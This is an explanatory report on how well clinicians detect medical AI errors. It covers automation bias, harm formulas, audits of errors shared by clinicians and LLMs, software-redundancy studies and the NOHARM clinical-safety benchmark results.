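# How well clinicians understand when medical AI fails, and what erratic errors mean for the risk of using it

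## What it means to know when a medical AI is wrong

Medical AI is software, trained on data, that does part of a clinician's work. It may mark a suspicious spot on a scan, estimate a patient's risk, draft a visit note or answer a clinical question. Some systems now match or beat doctors on vignettes, the written cases that researchers use in place of real patients. The same systems make serious mistakes elsewhere, often with no outward sign. How much good or harm they do in a clinic therefore depends partly on how well the people who buy and use them can tell when they are wrong.

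A primary care doctor sees a 68-year-old patient who has had a new headache for two weeks. His scalp is tender, and a blood test shows slight inflammation. The doctor considers giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness unless it is treated quickly with high-dose steroids. But most headaches are harmless, and steroids at that dose do harm too. She types the case into a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in text, and asks for a second opinion. Her next patient is already waiting when she reads the reply, which is fluent and orderly. It describes arteritis as unlikely and recommends painkillers and another visit in two weeks.

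Three kinds of knowledge would help a clinician decide whether to act on a medical AI tool's answer. She could know the tool's error rate, which is the share of all cases it gets wrong. She could know its error pattern, meaning which kinds of case it fails on, how often and how badly. Or she could recognise that this particular answer is wrong, regardless of how the tool performs on other patients.

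She can know the error rate without knowing either of the other two. In an invented example, a tool is wrong on 80 of 1,000 cases, an error rate of 8%, and 50 of the 1,000 are dangerous illnesses that resemble harmless ones. If the errors are spread evenly, the tool gets 4 of those 50 wrong. If 40 of the 80 errors fall on the dangerous cases, it is wrong on 80% of them and about 4% of the rest. A doctor who knows only the 8% cannot tell which of these tools she has, and that is most of what matters for the man with the headache.

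Knowing the tool's error pattern does not tell the doctor whether it is wrong about this patient either. A tool that misses most cases of arteritis will still be right about many patients who do not have it, so the doctor needs a specialist or a biopsy to find out whether this patient does. Conversely, a doctor who treated arteritis last month may see at once that the reply is wrong without knowing how often the tool errs.

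*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) offers a notation that distinguishes error rates, error patterns and single errors. A system *h* receives a case *x* and recommends an action *h(x)*. Its error boundary is a function *f* that assigns "true" to the pair (*x*, *h(x)*) if the recommendation is correct and "false" if it is not. The error rate is the share of cases on which *f* is false. The error pattern is which cases those are, with the severity of each error added. Spotting a single error means knowing the value of *f* for the current patient.

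### How errors look in different tools

Image-reading AI marks or grades findings on X-rays, mammograms and other images. It can miss a tumour or flag healthy tissue, and a radiologist can look at the same image and disagree.

Risk scores estimate a patient's chance of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An error in a single score is hard to define. If a patient with a 10% risk score develops sepsis, the score may still have been accurate, because about one in ten patients with that score should develop it. Errors become clear only across many patients, or when a score above a set threshold triggers an alarm and staff can count the missed cases and false alarms.

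LLM advice tools answer in prose and can go wrong in more ways. They can make errors of commission, recommending something harmful, or errors of omission, failing to recommend something needed. The reply about the headache is an error of omission if the man has arteritis, because painkillers are safe enough but leaving out steroids is dangerous. LLMs also hallucinate, meaning they state as fact something invented or unsupported by the source, such as a drug trial that never took place.

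A note-writing tool, which turns the conversation of a visit into a draft record, may hallucinate a lung examination that nobody performed. The clinician was in the room and ought to catch the error by checking the draft against her memory. But the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that people retain information better when they generate it themselves, so a clinician who leaves the note to software may remember less about the patient.

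Medical AI is no longer rare. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools. In the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) from the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body of US doctors, 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question reported using at least one kind of AI tool in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives 81%, but that includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. The 72% figure is therefore safer, though it is also self-reported. Much of the use is not directly for diagnosis, with 39% using AI for summaries of research and standards of care and 17% for help with diagnosis.

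### Error patterns and what users believe about them

Some error patterns are much easier to learn than others. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses software to predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital before offering a place in a costly outpatient programme. If the software errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else, the doctor can learn this and overrule the software for those patients. If it also errs on older patients with high blood pressure, the pattern is harder to remember. A noisy pattern is even harder to learn. For example, the software might err on 90% of young patients with low blood pressure but be right about the other 10% for no reason the doctor can see.

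Noise of this sort often arises because the doctor and the software have different information. The doctor may know that a patient skips his tablets, which the record does not show, while the software uses trends in laboratory results that she has no time to read. Two patients who look the same to her can therefore be quite different inputs to the software.

An erratic failure is an error that the user could not have predicted from the difficulty of the case or the system's earlier performance. An LLM that assesses five puzzling headaches correctly and then misjudges a textbook one has failed erratically. Doctors expect a colleague who handles hard cases to handle easy ones, and a doctor who expects the same of software will be least watchful in the easy cases where such failures do harm. Whether a failure is erratic depends on the user, however, because an engineer with access to the software's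 inputs might find a regular cause for a failure that no clinician could have predicted.

Users do not know the system's true error pattern, *f*, so they rely on a mental model, a working belief about what the system does well and where it fails, such as "good on drug doses, poor on rashes." Bansal and colleagues write this mental model as a second function, *m*, which assigns "trust" or "do not trust" to a case based on the features the user can see. Where *m* and *f* disagree, the user trusts a wrong answer or distrusts a correct one.

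Bansal and colleagues studied how such beliefs form, in online workers rather than clinicians. The workers judged objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. They couldn't judge the objects on their own, so they could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed. They gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. For one worker, Marvin erred on every small circle and nowhere else. She first learned to overrule it on small red circles, because she believed its errors were narrower than they were. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to overrule it on those too, and made another mistake on a red one. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. A doctor can also form too broad a belief, if she sees an LLM miss one case of arteritis and then ignores its advice on every headache.

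The workers had forty-five rounds to learn a rule as simple as "small circles", and they found out after each round how they had done. A primary care doctor gets neither that much practice nor such prompt feedback. If the man with the headache loses his sight, he may go straight to a hospital eye clinic, and she may not hear of it for months, if ever.

A doctor who learns the pattern can prevent some errors, as well as judge when to ignore the tool. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a combat game alongside an AI with deliberately planted faults. Players who understood a fault moved their own units to avoid triggering it. A doctor who knew that her LLM tends to miss drugs named late in a long history could do much the same by putting the drug list first. The paper also suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable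 AI may make a better partner than a more capable one that is hard to predict. That is only a suggestion based on a game, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper, notes that little research has yet compared different patterns of AI error.

Mental models also go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines how to update a system without upsetting what its users have learned to expect. A new version of the LLM may make fewer errors overall but fail on the headaches that the old version handled well. A doctor who had learned from experience to trust it on those headaches would then be misled.

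### Reliance and calibration

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes two ways to fall short. Misuse is relying on automation when that is unwarranted, as when the doctor sends the man home because of a wrong reply. Disuse is rejecting help that would have been good, as when she dismisses the LLM's correct warning of arteritis because she distrusts chatbots. Disuse matters too, though it is easy to overlook in a discussion of safety. Handler reports several studies from 2025 in which LLMs matched or outperformed physicians on fixed written cases, and a tool that is sometimes better than its user helps only if the user sometimes defers to it.

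Lee and See also divide the match between trust and a system's capability into three parts, which are close to the three kinds of knowledge. Trust can match the system's overall capability, which requires a fair idea of the error rate. It can vary by function, so that a doctor trusts an LLM on drug interactions but doubts it on rashes, which requires some grasp of the error pattern. It can also follow changes in capability from moment to moment, and spotting a single error is the extreme case of this.

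In medicine and statistics, "calibration" usually means agreement between stated or felt confidence and how often the judgment is right. The word is sometimes used more broadly, but this narrower sense is more useful. If an AI image reader rates each of 100 X-rays as 90% likely to show pneumonia, about 90 of those patients should have it. Likewise, about nine in ten of the LLM answers that a doctor feels 90% sure about should be correct. Calibration is difficult when the output is prose, because a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. AHRQ warns that clinicians may over-trust polished output that seems confident and gives no explanation.

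### Why vigilance falls when errors are rare

Automation bias, which predates LLMs, is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians failed to correct a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In the experiment behind *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants acted on false alerts and also overlooked dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no alert. The reply about the headache advised that the case was normal, and automation bias is reportedly strongest with that kind of advice, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*.

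A shared error, where the model and the unaided clinician both get a case wrong, is even harder to catch. If the doctor had suspected a tension headache from the start, the LLM's answer would have looked like confirmation. AHRQ notes that clinicians may scrutinise an output less when it fits what they already suspect.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for most missed errors, because checks rarely find one. Suppose that an LLM is wrong once in 50 answers and that a doctor consults it ten times a day. She meets about one error a working week. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking every answer takes her 100 minutes a week, and about 49 of the 50 checks find nothing wrong. If a better version is wrong once in 500 answers, she goes about ten weeks between errors, so she has less reason to check and gets less practice at spotting them. Researchers on automation call the poor monitoring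 of a generally reliable system complacency, and AHRQ uses the term vigilance decrement for the gradual loss of alertness.

Lee and See give an example of this from outside medicine. The automated navigation of a cruise ship, the *Royal Majesty*, malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, people who only supervise a system that very rarely fails become worse at predicting what it will do, and they may struggle to find the source of the problem when it does fail. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives a clinical example, in which a usually reliable system receives an input unlike its training data and confidently reports a low risk of cancer to a busy clinician, who stops considering alternatives.

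Experience does not seem to prevent complacency about automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found complacency in both novices and experts, mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and concluded that practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, however, says that various measures can reduce the bias, though none reliably removes it. It is also not obvious that a hospital should look for sceptics. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. All of this research concerns spotting single errors, and most of it comes from cockpits, control rooms and alert systems. Experiments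 with clinicians are needed to show how far it applies to a doctor reading an LLM's prose.

### Who makes which judgement

Clinicians are expected to judge whether the AI is wrong in each individual case. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, but these clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention (BMJ Future Health, 2026). In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that this vigilance is an unreliable safeguard.

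A health executive judges a system once per purchase, without seeing individual patients. The executive needs to estimate deployment risk, which is the expected harm from using the system in care, after accounting for the errors that people catch and the errors that the system prevents. Besides the vendor's error rate, the executive needs to know which patients the errors affect and how many errors the staff will notice, so an estimate that assumes perfectly alert doctors will be too low.

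No one is naturally responsible for knowing the pattern of an AI's errors. A single doctor sees too few failures of any one kind to recognize a pattern. An executive could pool the records of hundreds of doctors, but only if someone records the errors. Most physicians would like more involvement in the decision to adopt AI. In the AMA survey, 55% wanted a consulting role in adoption and another 30% wanted responsibility for it.

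Some doctors already decide for themselves whether to use an AI tool. Handler cites the spread of OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, as a sign that doctors often go around their IT departments. A doctor who does this makes the purchaser's judgement as well as the clinician's, based on her own handful of cases.

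## Why average accuracy does not measure the risk of deployment

A vendor offers a hospital an LLM that gave the right diagnosis in 95% of test cases. The hospital's executives may have only this figure when they decide whether to buy the LLM, but the risk of deploying it also depends on other quantities.

### Harm from errors that nobody catches

The expected undetected harm per case is

*H* = Σₖ *w*ₖ × *e*ₖ × (1 − *c*ₖ) × *s*ₖ

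where *k* runs over types of case, such as new headaches in patients over 50. For each type, *w* is its share of all cases, *e* is the model's error rate on it, *c* is the chance that the clinician catches an error, and *s* is the severity of an uncaught error, on whatever scale the hospital chooses. The average of *e* over all cases is the error rate. The separate values of *e* and *s* make up the error pattern, and *c* measures how well clinicians spot single errors. A vendor can estimate *e*, at least for patients like those in its tests. It cannot supply *c*, which depends on the hospital's own staff and how busy they are.

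An invented example with 10,000 cases, all errors being equally severe, shows how much *c* matters.

| Model's accuracy | Errors | Share that clinicians catch | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| 95% | 500 | 30% | 350 |
| 98% | 200 | 10% | 180 |

The first two tools are equally accurate, but clinicians miss seven times as many errors with one as with the other. The third tool makes the fewest errors, but clinicians still miss more errors with it than with the first. They would have to catch 75% of the third tool's errors to miss only 50, and people tend to check less when a system is rarely wrong.

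An average catch rate can mislead as badly as an average accuracy. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 cases are routine and 1,000 are hard. The model is wrong on 2% of the routine cases and 32% of the hard ones, so it makes 180 + 320 = 500 errors and is still 95% accurate. Clinicians catch 95% of the errors on routine cases but only 45% on hard ones. If the hospital tests them by planting errors at random among all the cases, it will measure a catch rate of 90% and expect them to miss 50 of the model's errors. They will actually miss 185, 9 on routine cases and 176 on hard ones, because most of the model's errors are on the hard cases, where clinicians catch fewer of them.

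Severity can widen the gap further. The two tools in the earlier example each made 80 errors, but the first got 4 dangerous cases wrong and the second got 40 wrong. If an uncaught error on a dangerous case counts as 100 units of harm and any other uncaught error counts as 1, and clinicians catch half the errors of each kind, the first tool causes 238 units of harm and the second causes 2,020.

### Counting the errors that clinician and model share

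*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that a hospital measure the overlap between its clinicians' errors and an LLM's before adopting the model. Evaluators first record the diagnosis and plan of a clinician who has not seen the model's answer. They then run the model on the same information, using a version locked against changes during the audit, and score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case falls into one of four cells. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, the counts are as follows:

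| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 shared successes | 60 model-only errors |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 clinician-only errors | 15 shared errors |

The model might help the clinician avoid the 80 errors that only the clinician makes. The 60 errors that only the model makes are a danger, because a clinician who follows the model in those cases replaces a right answer with a wrong one. On the 15 shared errors, neither can correct the other.

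Of 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong on 95 (9.5%) and the model on 75 (7.5%). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). The observed rate is 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%), about 2.1 times as high, so multiplying the two error rates underestimates how often both fail by about half. The clinicians are wrong on 20% of the cases the model gets wrong (15 of 75), but on only 8.6% of the cases it gets right (80 of 925).

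Amoei and colleagues suggest that a site limit the shared-error rate to a set multiple, such as 1.2 times, of the rate expected if errors were independent. In the example, that limit is about 8.6 shared errors per 1,000 cases, and the tool exceeds it.

A thousand cases are still too few to show that a tool passes. If the whole confidence interval has to lie below the limit, the tool passes only if the site finds two or fewer shared errors in 1,000 cases, although chance alone would produce about seven. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of such audits. Nearly all the others would be inconclusive, and the site would have to examine more cases or restrict the tool's use. With 20,000 cases, the site could accept about 145 shared errors, compared with the 142 expected by chance, and the pass rate would rise to 60%. Few hospitals could establish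 the true diagnosis in that many cases for every tool they consider.

Assessing rare harms requires even more cases. A serious outcome that occurs in about 1% of cases would turn up about ten times in 1,000. Amoei and colleagues treat that as the minimum for detecting such events, but it is not enough to estimate their rate precisely. They also want a stricter limit on overlap for serious-harm cases, for which a site will have the least data.

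The limit of 1.2 is only an illustration, and the paper does not derive it from harm to patients. The tool that fails the test is right on 80 of the 95 cases the clinicians get wrong, so rejecting it would give up a lot of potential help. A model that erred at random on 30% of cases would make errors independent of the clinicians' errors, but would still share about 29 with them. The audit also requires the model to be accurate enough, which helps guard against this, but a hospital would do better to look at the four counts, weighted by severity, than at the ratio alone.

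Nobody has shown that the audit works in practice. Amoei and colleagues call their framework conceptual and know of no published four-cell breakdown for unaided clinicians and a locked LLM on a hospital's own cases. They did not measure whether errors stay independent once clinicians use the model in daily work, and trials suggest that the overlap in errors depends partly on who answers first. They also acknowledge that a site can run the audit only where it can establish the right answer, and that repeating the audit will be hardest where vendors update their models often. The first stage of the audit examines both the clinicians' and the model's error patterns. To learn whether clinicians spot the model's errors, the site would have to repeat that stage with clinicians who can see the model's answers.

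### Why separately built systems fail together

A doctor may err because she is tired or has just seen a similar patient, while an LLM may err because of the order of the facts in the prompt. These different causes might lead to errors on different cases, and comparisons on vignettes partly support this. But a doctor and an LLM can both get the same case wrong without a common cause.

Software engineers had a similar hope in the 1970s and 1980s for N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, most of them are very unlikely to fail at once.

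Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too hopeful. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on input *x*. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ over all inputs. The chance that two both fail on the same input is the average of θ², which exceeds the square of the average of θ by the variance of θ. So even if the programmers never meet, their programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard.

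Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, equally likely condition, each has a 60% chance. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the two were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. The actual figure is 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². The gap is small here but can be much larger when failures are rare. In another of their invented examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would cut failures more than 100,000-fold. If some inputs are harder than others, as their model allows, the vote cuts failures only about 100-fold.

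A clinician and an LLM differ more than two programs written to the same specification, so how many errors they share beyond chance depends on whether the same cases are hard for both. If the clinician's hard cases were the model's easy ones, they would share fewer errors than chance predicts. But a modest overlap in which cases are hard is enough to reproduce the audit example exactly. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 cases are ordinary, with clinicians erring on 6% and the model on 5%, and 100 are hard, with clinicians erring on 41% and the model on 30%. Within each group, the errors are independent. The clinicians still make 95 errors and the model 75, and they share 2.7 errors on the ordinary cases and 12.3 on the hard ones, for a total of 15.

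Amoei and colleagues suggest that when overlap is concentrated in an identifiable group of cases, a site can use the tool only for the others. In this example, not using the model on the hard cases would avoid most of the shared errors. It would also give up about 29 of the 80 possible rescues, because the hard cases are a tenth of the total but contain more than a third of the errors that the model could correct. High overlap therefore calls for caution in hard cases, but doesn't always justify rejecting the model altogether.

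The best-known test of independence comes from software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more cases and compared its outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

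Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight versions failed together.

Some of the common faults came from the same gap in understanding. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Attending the same university did not explain the overlap, because the common faults the researchers first examined each appeared in versions from both universities. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of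 a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that testing may remove individual mistakes and leave the common ones.

The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misdescribed their work. The modest conclusion that is useful to a hospital is that systems developed separately may still fail on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues point out that because LLMs learn largely from text written by people, they may also absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians.

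Mammography offers more direct evidence, though for image-reading AI rather than LLMs. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 breast cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every scan. Each woman had an earlier scan that both radiologists had reported as normal. Experts reviewed the earlier scans and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and missed.

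Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that the experts classed as truly detected at screening. The AI was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer that the radiologists had missed as one they had detected, but its errors overlapped only partly with theirs. The models also did worse on tumours that two radiologists marked in different places. The researchers tested the models on known cancers and had tuned them on images from the same programme, so these figures do not measure how many extra cancers a clinic would find or how many false alarms it would have to investigate.

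Other evidence suggests that radiologists and AI miss somewhat different cancers. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) examined 26 cancers on which a commercial AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The 15 cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that radiologists missed. Calcifications, small deposits of calcium that can signal cancer, also seemed less common in the cancers that the AI missed, but this could easily be due to chance. If the size difference holds up, radiologists could learn this pattern and look again for small tumours when the AI flags nothing. But the sample is small, and because it includes only disagreements, it cannot show how often the AI and radiologists both miss a cancer.

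### Errors prevented and errors introduced

The formula for undetected harm leaves out the errors that a tool prevents. The audit example makes it possible to add them. Let *r* be the chance that a clinician who is wrong accepts the model's right advice, and *q* the chance that a clinician who is right accepts its wrong advice. If all errors are equally severe, the net number of errors that the tool removes per 1,000 cases is

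80 × *r* − 60 × *q*

A clinician who always followed the model would have *r* = *q* = 1 and would make 20 fewer errors, going from 95 to the model's 75. With *r* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.3, she would avoid 56 errors and add 18, leaving 57, which is fewer than the model makes alone. But with *r* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.7, she would avoid 40 errors and add 42. She would then make 97 errors instead of 95, even though the model is more accurate than she is.

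For this to happen when all errors are equally severe, clinicians must accept wrong advice at more than 1.33 times the rate at which they accept right advice. They could do so because right advice corrects a clinician only when she has already reached a wrong conclusion, and she may be sure of that conclusion. Wrong advice may also be hard to check, as with a fluent account of a rare disease. Experiments are needed to find out whether real clinicians behave this way.

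A tool can more easily do net harm if the errors it introduces are worse than the ones it prevents. If they are twice as severe, a clinician who accepts half of all its advice prevents 40 units of harm and causes 60. Her patients are worse off, even though the model is more accurate than she is and she is no more likely to accept bad advice than good.

Average accuracy would be enough if clinicians accepted right and wrong advice equally often and all errors were equally severe, because the net effect would then depend only on the difference between the two error rates. If the clinicians and the model shared 5 errors instead of 15, with the same overall error rates, the model could correct 90 errors and introduce 70, which is still a difference of 20. Lower overlap helps only if clinicians can tell good advice from bad. With *r* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.3, it raises the net number of errors removed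 from 38 to 42. With *r* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.7, it makes the result worse because clinicians have more disagreements to resolve badly.

A hospital can therefore be worse off after a vendor improves its model. Suppose an update cuts the model's errors from 75 to 70 but raises the number it shares with clinicians from 15 to 35. The model's advice could now correct 60 clinician errors and introduce 35 new ones. The clinician with *r* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.3 then removes a net total of about 32 errors, down from 38. Amoei and colleagues call this sort of change "complementarity drift". They recommend that hospitals repeat the audit after any important update and include a right to the necessary logs in the purchase contract.

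They also propose sending every disagreement between the clinician and the model to a second clinician who judges the case independently, so that the decision doesn't rely on the first clinician choosing between the two answers. In their example, at least 140 of every 1,000 cases would need this second review, which is considerable extra work for a tool that the hospital may have bought to save time.

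### How accurate a tool must be

An executive may still want a minimum accuracy to ask for. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, uses a simulation to estimate one for nurses with different levels of experience. Its main equation is

error = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

where reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the AI. Reliance depends in turn on the AI's accuracy, the nurse's experience and the complexity of the task. For a novice on a complex task with an AI that is 70% accurate, the model puts reliance at about 88%, so the predicted error rate is 0.88 × 0.30, or about 26%.

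Working backwards from a target error rate gives the accuracy that the AI would need.

| Nurse and task | Accuracy needed for under 10% error | Accuracy needed for under 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, complex task | 89% | 78% |
| Novice, simple task | 85% | 67% |
| Ten years' experience, complex task | 88% | 74% |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 81% | 54% |

These numbers are not suitable for a purchasing policy. Tajima estimated the link between accuracy and reliance from three experiments with 3,502 online workers, who used software to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima chose the values for the effects of experience and complexity on theoretical grounds, not from those data, so the result that novices need a more accurate tool follows largely from an assumption that they rely on it more. Tajima presents the thresholds as illustrations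 and says that nurses' actual behaviour still has to be tested. The paper also takes 50% to 70% as the accuracy of general LLMs on complex clinical tasks, but that range comes from studies published in 2024 and is a poor guide to current models.

When the AI's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, people's reliance on it rose by only about 2. This estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that people rely on a poor tool almost as much as on a good one.

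The main equation also assumes that a nurse who ignores the AI is always right. Tajima therefore tested a second version,

error = *R* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *p*)

where *R* is reliance, *A* is the AI's accuracy and *p* is the nurse's accuracy when she decides for herself. For novices on complex tasks this changes little, because they nearly always follow the AI. For experienced nurses on simple tasks it matters a great deal. Even with a perfect AI, the model has them ignoring its advice about 43% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time on their own, their error rate cannot fall below 8.6%, however good the AI becomes. If they are right 70% of the time or less, no AI can get them under 10%.

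Both equations assume that nurses follow right advice no more often than wrong advice. When Tajima added the ability to tell right advice from wrong, it had a larger effect than ten years of experience. If novices on complex tasks reject half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise have followed, the AI accuracy needed to keep errors under 20% drops from 78% to 52%.

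## Tests of models on their own: where they beat doctors and where they fail

Researchers can test a medical LLM without any clinician reading its answers. Such a test estimates how often the model makes errors and how serious they are. With enough varied cases, it also shows part of the pattern in those errors, but it cannot show whether a doctor would notice a particular one. A vendor's claim of 95% accuracy probably comes from this kind of test, so a purchaser needs to know how researchers build these tests and how well a good result on one task predicts performance on another.

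### How NOHARM scores harm

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring scheme. It measures the harm a model's advice could do if a doctor followed it as written. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reported results for 31 models in December 2025. Its July 2026 revision tested 45 LLMs and four clinical AI tools, which search medical articles or guidelines before they answer.

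The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the record. Physicians searched a database of 4,356 of these consultations from 2023 and 2024, picked 149 candidates and rewrote the details to conceal the patients' identities. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Reviewers made small changes to 61% of the cases, adding missing facts or acceptable alternatives, so the cases are somewhat tidier than the questions doctors send.

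The team asked eight LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to suggest both good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 options, such as ordering a urine culture or sending the patient to the emergency department. If none of the eight models suggested a useful action, it could be missing from the list, and no model would then lose marks for leaving it out.

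Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's scores, for a total of 12,747 ratings. A score of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Scores from 4 to 6 are equivocal. Errors are severe for actions scored 1 or 9, moderate for 2 or 8, and mild for 3 or 7.

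In one study, an error counts as severe only if all three raters agree; otherwise it is rated one level lower. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which tests whether models repeat a clinician's harmful suggestions, instead keeps the more severe label when two raters disagree. The same advice could be rated severe in one study and moderate in the other, so rates of "severe" error are not directly comparable between benchmarks.

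The models answer in free text. In the revised version, one LLM picks out the recommended actions and matches them to the list, and another reviews the matches. This automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either one is low. Precision is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. The weights are 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe.

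Suppose experts want three things for the man with the headache: steroids at once (severe if omitted), a referral for biopsy (moderate) and a follow-up visit (mild). A reply that recommends only the biopsy and the visit contains no bad advice, so its precision is 100%, and a grader who looked only for false statements would give it full marks. Because it omits the steroids, its recall is 9 ÷ 33, or 27%, and its F1 score is about 43%.

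### The models of 2025

In the December 2025 version, the best models made 11.8 to 14.6 severe errors per 100 cases. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* gives figures for individual models, which can be compared with a hypothetical system that recommends nothing.

| System | Severe errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1 |
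| GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| Recommending nothing | 29 |
| o4 mini | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.1 |

One case can contain several severe errors, so the share of cases with at least one was lower, ranging from about 9% for the best models to 22% for the worst.

The two weakest models in the table, o4 mini and GPT-4o mini, did worse than a system that recommends nothing. Such a system makes every possible severe omission but gives no harmful advice, so at least 11 of the 40 severe errors made by o4 mini and GPT-4o mini must have been harmful advice rather than omissions.

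The ranking of the six best models means little because they were statistically indistinguishable. GPT-5 did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model. Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's models tended to avoid equivocal recommendations, which made them somewhat less safe. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to be less restrained, its safety score improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash became less safe when it was less restrained. A model's error rate therefore depends on its instructions, and a hospital that buys a product built on a well-tested model may get different instructions from the ones tested.

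Ten physicians answered 30% of the cases. They did worse than the best LLM on safety and worse than the average LLM on completeness, meaning the share of highly appropriate actions they recommended. They were no better or worse at avoiding equivocal care. The sample was small, and specialists wrote the answer key, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the models would do against specialists. In the larger study of 101 generalist physicians that accompanied the 2026 revision, many AI systems working alone still scored higher than the doctors, including doctors who had AI help.

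### What the 2026 revision changed

In July 2026, Wu and colleagues reported potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among them. As a group, they also had higher F1 scores than four leading general models (one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, plus the best open-weight model).

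The 2.9% can't be compared directly with the 9% of the best models in 2025, because the scoring must have changed. In 2025, recommending nothing led to 29 severe errors in 100 cases, so at most 29% of cases could have had one. In 2026, the figure was 37% of cases, though recommending nothing cannot have become more dangerous on the same 100 cases. Some of the models' improvement is probably real, since their best result fell while the result for recommending nothing rose, but the 9% and 2.9% don't show how much.

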